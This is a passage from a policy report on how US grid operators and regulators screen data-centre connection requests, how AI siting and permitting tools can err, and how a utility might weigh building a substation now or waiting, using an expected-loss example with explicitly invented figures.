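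PJM has tightened its checks on large customers for the demand forecast it will publish in January 2027. It has no queue for these customers and relies on utilities to report them. Twelve utilities presented their figures in September. PJM (2026) now requires utilities to report the status of each contract, ask customers whether they have applied elsewhere, and give the state regulator a chance to comment. To count in the near-term years of the forecast, a project needs a firm commitment, such as an obligation to take electricity. Later projects can count as "non-firm", with greater uncertainty. For the first time, PJM also hired an independent consultant, Charles River Associates, to assess how AI adoption and shortages of power or materials could affect demand.

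These checks target the error in the substation example, where the forecast counted every application in full. The consultant could show that the regional total is implausible, but not whether this developer will come to this city. The duplicate check relies on the developer's answer, and a developer who fears losing its place has a reason not to disclose its other applications.

### What regulators have asked for

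In June 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for large loads, meaning single customers big enough to affect planning. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not change the operators' tariffs, which are the approved terms and prices of grid service. FERC's findings about PJM, one of the six operators, are preliminary, but they show what rules FERC wants.

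FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that needs at least 50 megawatts and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. It deals separately with data centres that share a connection with a power plant. It wants PJM to consider a non-refundable application fee, readiness tests that get stricter as the study proceeds, and disclosure of any similar request pending for the same customer. Customers would also sign an agreement to pay a minimum share of the costs if they used less power than planned or never connected.

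Another of FERC's suggestions would expose some discarded options by requiring a study to consider ways to get more out of the existing grid, such as better conductors or line ratings that change with the weather. If the planner chose a conventional upgrade instead, they would have to show in the report why the alternatives were infeasible or would be no cheaper or faster. No other rule discussed so far comes as close to making a utility explain what its screening tool dropped. But FERC lists only transmission technologies, so the explanation wouldn't cover a contract that pays customers to cut their demand.

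FERC also wants these studies finished within 60 to 90 days. That leaves little time to gather independent evidence, so a reviewer would need most of it before the study started.

Consumer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order didn't settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut supply to large loads that had no matching new generation. It said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

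All six operators filed new proposals in November. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM's one-year review would study generation and large loads together, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own generation, and clearer costs. PJM would also screen projects quickly at the start, so that developers could decide early whether to put up money. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines. None of the proposals was binding by early December.

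MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central US, proposed charging customers a non-refundable fee of $250,000 and making them pay for upgrades even if they never built the site, according to Gayed. The fee should discourage idle requests, but a developer planning a billion-dollar campus could apply in ten places for $2.5 million. Having to pay for the upgrades is a much stronger test of whether the developer is serious.

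NERC has concentrated on how data centres behave once connected. Its Level 3 alert, the most serious kind it issues, was due for publication on 4 May. The draft that went to NERC's board in April listed seven "essential actions". Under the draft, planners should collect details such as how fast a data centre's demand can change, how its protective equipment responds to a fault, and whether it will train AI or mine cryptocurrency. They should study the stability of affected areas at least once a year, and review those studies when a facility grows or changes its settings. Grid owners should install recorders that show what each facility does during a disturbance.

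Utilities had to report their progress to NERC by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions. The reporting form had 29 multiple-choice questions and one open-ended question. NERC asked for no data, so a utility's answers wouldn't show whether its studies had become more accurate.

NERC's mandatory standards didn't apply to data centres when it published its voluntary guideline in May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) describes the guideline's advice on long-term planning, which includes testing scenarios where new power plants are late and distinguishing demand that needs constant supply from demand a utility can interrupt. NERC also asks developers for updated information on a facility as designed and as built. These updates matter because a developer may change its computing equipment after the study,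 and so change how the site responds to a fault.

### Tools that choose sites and draft permits

Siting software typically combines maps of land ownership, slopes, wetlands, roads and power lines, and scores each plot. Finding the local rules is harder, because they are spread across thousands of ordinances. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory reported in 2024 that a language model guided by a decision tree could extract limits on wind farms from these documents with 85 to 90 percent accuracy. They found the errors by comparing the model's answers with the ordinances.

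At that rate, a tool that read one rule for each of 200 plots would get 20 to 30 of them wrong. Somebody would probably notice a wrongly approved plot when the utility applied for a permit, but a wrongly rejected plot would disappear from the list, and nobody would have a reason to look at it again. Newer models are probably more accurate, but a rejected plot is still harder to check than an approved one. The utility can find wrongly rejected plots by having someone read the original rules for a random sample of the rejections.

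Other tools help with environmental reviews and permits. PermitAI, a set of tools that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built for the US Department of Energy, searches past environmental reviews and helps officials sort public comments. In 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports nuclear developers need for a licence, for people to check and refine.

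The best-documented errors come from other kinds of public document. In 2025 the Norwegian city of Tromsø used AI to help write a report supporting a plan to close schools. Journalists at the local newspaper *iTromsø* looked up the sources and found that several didn't exist. The same year, an academic in Sydney noticed invented references in a report that Deloitte had written for the Australian government, and the firm repaid part of its fee. In both cases, outsiders who knew the subject or looked for the sources caught errors that the organisations' own checks had missed.

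A reader can catch an invented reference fairly easily by searching for it. Citing a real survey of the wrong wetland, or leaving out a nearby well, could do more damage in an environmental review. To catch these errors, a reviewer has to open the source and know the site.

Some of the companies that supply planning tools also want grid connections. Google's parent company develops the tools PJM is adopting, and Google runs data centres in Virginia and Ohio, both in PJM's region. Google also has a large data centre in the South Carolina county where Santee Cooper, its demand-forecasting partner, is based. Microsoft, which supplied the technology for the nuclear licensing tool, needs large amounts of power for its data centres.

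There is no sign that any of these tools has favoured its supplier. But a supplier that also wants substations gains if a forecast counts data-centre demand generously, and it could gain from seeing its rivals' applications. The utility can reduce these risks by controlling the settings and the data, and by keeping the supplier's staff out of decisions on the supplier's own projects. It can also run identical test applications through the tool under different company names to check whether the name affects the results.

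### Build now or wait?

All the figures in this example are invented. The substation for the data centre costs $400 million, and all of that is wasted if the data centre never comes. If the utility waits and the data centre does come, rushed construction and lost revenue cost $300 million. With *p* as the chance that it comes, the average losses are:

building now: (1 − *p*) × $400 million

waiting: *p* × $300 million

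The two average losses are equal when *p* is 400 ÷ 700, or about 57 percent. Above that, building is better. The planner's AI model puts the chance at 70 percent, which gives an average loss of $120 million for building and $210 million for waiting, so the utility builds. But if the true chance is 40 percent, building loses $240 million on average and waiting loses $120 million, so trusting the model costs an extra $120 million on average.

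The planner only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 57 percent, so she should look for evidence that could move the estimate across that threshold. Spending three weeks improving the economic data wouldn't change the decision if it only moved the estimate from 70 to 66 percent.

Asking whether the developer has also applied to a neighbouring utility could change the decision. Suppose 30 percent of developers who built had also applied elsewhere, compared with 75 percent of those who never built. Out of 1,000 projects like this one, the model predicts that 700 will be built and 300 won't. Developers would have applied elsewhere for 210 of the 700 and 225 of the 300. So if this developer has applied elsewhere, the chance that it builds here is 210 out of 435, or 48 percent, and the utility should wait. If it hasn't, the chance rises to 87 percent and the utility should build.

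Knowing the answer before deciding cuts the average loss from $120 million to $93 million. It would therefore be worth paying up to $27 million for a reliable answer that might come from a few phone calls. (This assumes that the model hasn't already taken duplicate applications into account. If it has, she would be counting the same evidence twice.)

She should check the $300 million estimate just as carefully. If waiting would cost less than about $171 million, it is the better choice even if the model's 70 percent is right. The developer, which wants the substation, may have supplied part of the $300 million estimate. The utility may also profit from building, since regulators usually let utilities earn a return on what they invest.

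The utility can also change the options. It could buy the land and order the transformers now for $100 million, then wait for firmer evidence before building. Suppose this reduces the cost of delay from $300 million to $80 million if the data centre comes. Or it could let the data centre connect early on condition that it cuts its demand when the grid is short of capacity, which might reduce the cost of delay to $180 million. It could also require the developer to guarantee $250 million of the substation's cost.

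| Option (invented figures, in $ million) | Loss if it never comes | Loss if it comes | Average loss at 70% | Average loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 400 | 0 | 120 | 240 |
| Wait | 0 | 300 | 210 | 120 |
| Buy land and transformers, then wait | 100 | 80 | 86 | 92 |
| Wait, with an interruptible connection | 0 | 180 | 126 | 72 |
| Build now, with a $250 million guarantee | 150 | 0 | 45 | 90 |

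Building in stages is better than building now or waiting when the chance is between about 31 and 79 percent. If the model's estimate is 70 percent and a sceptical colleague's is 40, both support the staged plan, so planners can choose it without resolving the disagreement.

The interruptible connection raises the break-even chance for building now to 69 percent, so the model's 70 percent only just justifies the substation. PJM has proposed similar services for customers that can cut their demand within five minutes. According to Gayed, a customer would lose the service for 120 days after missing one instruction and permanently after missing two.

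The guarantee lowers the break-even chance to 33 percent because the developer, instead of other customers, pays for most of the waste if the data centre never comes. It doesn't make the substation more useful. A developer with a weak project may refuse to sign, and a refusal is good evidence that the project is weak. The guarantee should come from a bank or a parent company with assets, since a company created for one project may have nothing to pay with.

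Guarantees of this kind can also fail to cover costs that arise further away. The Kansas utility commission told FERC that its plan makes large customers pay a minimum amount towards transmission, but the plan can't protect Kansans if the wider region builds lines for data centres that never arrive.

### Who checks what, from request to construction

Existing rules cover only parts of the oversight this decision needs. The rest of the design below is inferred from how reviewers fail and what helps them.

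When the request arrives, an engineer who gains nothing from winning the customer should decide whether it is ready for study. She needs to see the developer's rights to the land, its financing, any signed tenant, the schedule for increasing demand and its other applications. AI can find these in the paperwork, but she should also read some of the pages it didn't flag. PJM already requires utilities to ask about duplicate requests. We infer that she should also check the answers against land records and neighbouring utilities' lists, and be able to refuse a study until the developer provides the evidence. FERC's proposed readiness tests would support that power to refuse.

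Someone outside the utility should then decide how much of the 300 megawatts enters the regional forecast. PJM already reviews what utilities submit and sets the final adjustment. Its forecasters should see the probability that the utility's model gave the project and compare it with the share of similar past requests that became metered demand. No rule seems to require this comparison, but a probability of 70 percent is hard to challenge without it. The forecasters should also be able to reduce the amount counted or leave the project out.

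For the network study, the planner needs a list of every change that AI agents made to the input files, and every option the software dropped, with the reason. The need for a list of agents' changes is an inference. Her independent evidence should include recordings of how similar data centres behaved during real faults. NERC wants grid owners to collect these recordings but doesn't require them to. She should be able to reject the study, or refuse the connection until the developer shows that the data centre can stay connected through a routine disturbance. PJM asked FERC in November to approve rules on this.

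A different body decides on the site. FERC's order acknowledges that states keep authority over the siting and construction of large-load projects, and environmental law may also require a review. The permitting authority's own specialist, not the applicant's consultant, should open every source behind a claim that could decide the outcome, visit the site, and look at a sample of the plots that the siting tool rejected. The specialist can refuse the permit or send the application back. Laws require the permits, but the source checks described here are this report's inference. A US federal agency that drafted its review with AI might also have to meet the government's safeguards for high-impact uses.

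Before the utility commits the money, a named executive should see the break-even chance, the staged plan and two estimates of how likely the data centre is to come. One estimate should come from the model and the other from a challenger who hasn't yet seen the model's. The executive can approve a single stage, demand a larger guarantee or reject the project. If the utility wants customers to pay, its state commission should see the same evidence while it can still refuse. FERC's proposed cost agreement would cover the guarantee, but the two estimates and the commission's early review are inferences.

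Responsibility should stay with the same executive position during construction, and whoever holds it should check before each new stage whether anything has changed. A record of the earlier reasoning makes this possible even for someone new to the job.

| Gate | What to record | What reopens the decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer's answers on duplicates, and who checked them | It loses its land, tenant or financing | PJM requires the question; the rest is inferred |
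| Forecast | Megawatts counted, the probability, and who chose it | Another utility reports the same project | PJM requires contract status; the rest is inferred |
| Network study | Input files, agents' changes, dropped options | New computing equipment, size or protection settings | NERC advises restudy; FERC proposes reasons for rejecting some technologies; the rest is inferred |
| Site and permit | Passages that AI drafted, and sources the specialist opened | A false citation or a missed local rule | Laws require permits; these records are inferred |
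| Commitment | Break-even chance, both estimates, the executive's signature | New evidence moves the estimate across the break-even chance | FERC proposes a cost agreement; the rest is inferred |
| Construction | Money spent, and money the utility could still save by stopping | A missed payment or milestone, or a large cost increase | Inferred |

The later gates are much weaker than the earlier ones. Suppose the utility has spent $250 million of the $400 million when it learns that the chance of the data centre coming has fallen to 40 percent. Stopping would save only $150 million, while being unprepared if the data centre comes would still cost $300 million. The break-even chance for continuing is therefore 150 ÷ 450, or 33 percent, so the utility should finish the substation even though it shouldn't have started it. A phone call to the neighbouring utility before the first contract could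 have prevented this, but at this stage the call wouldn't change the decision.
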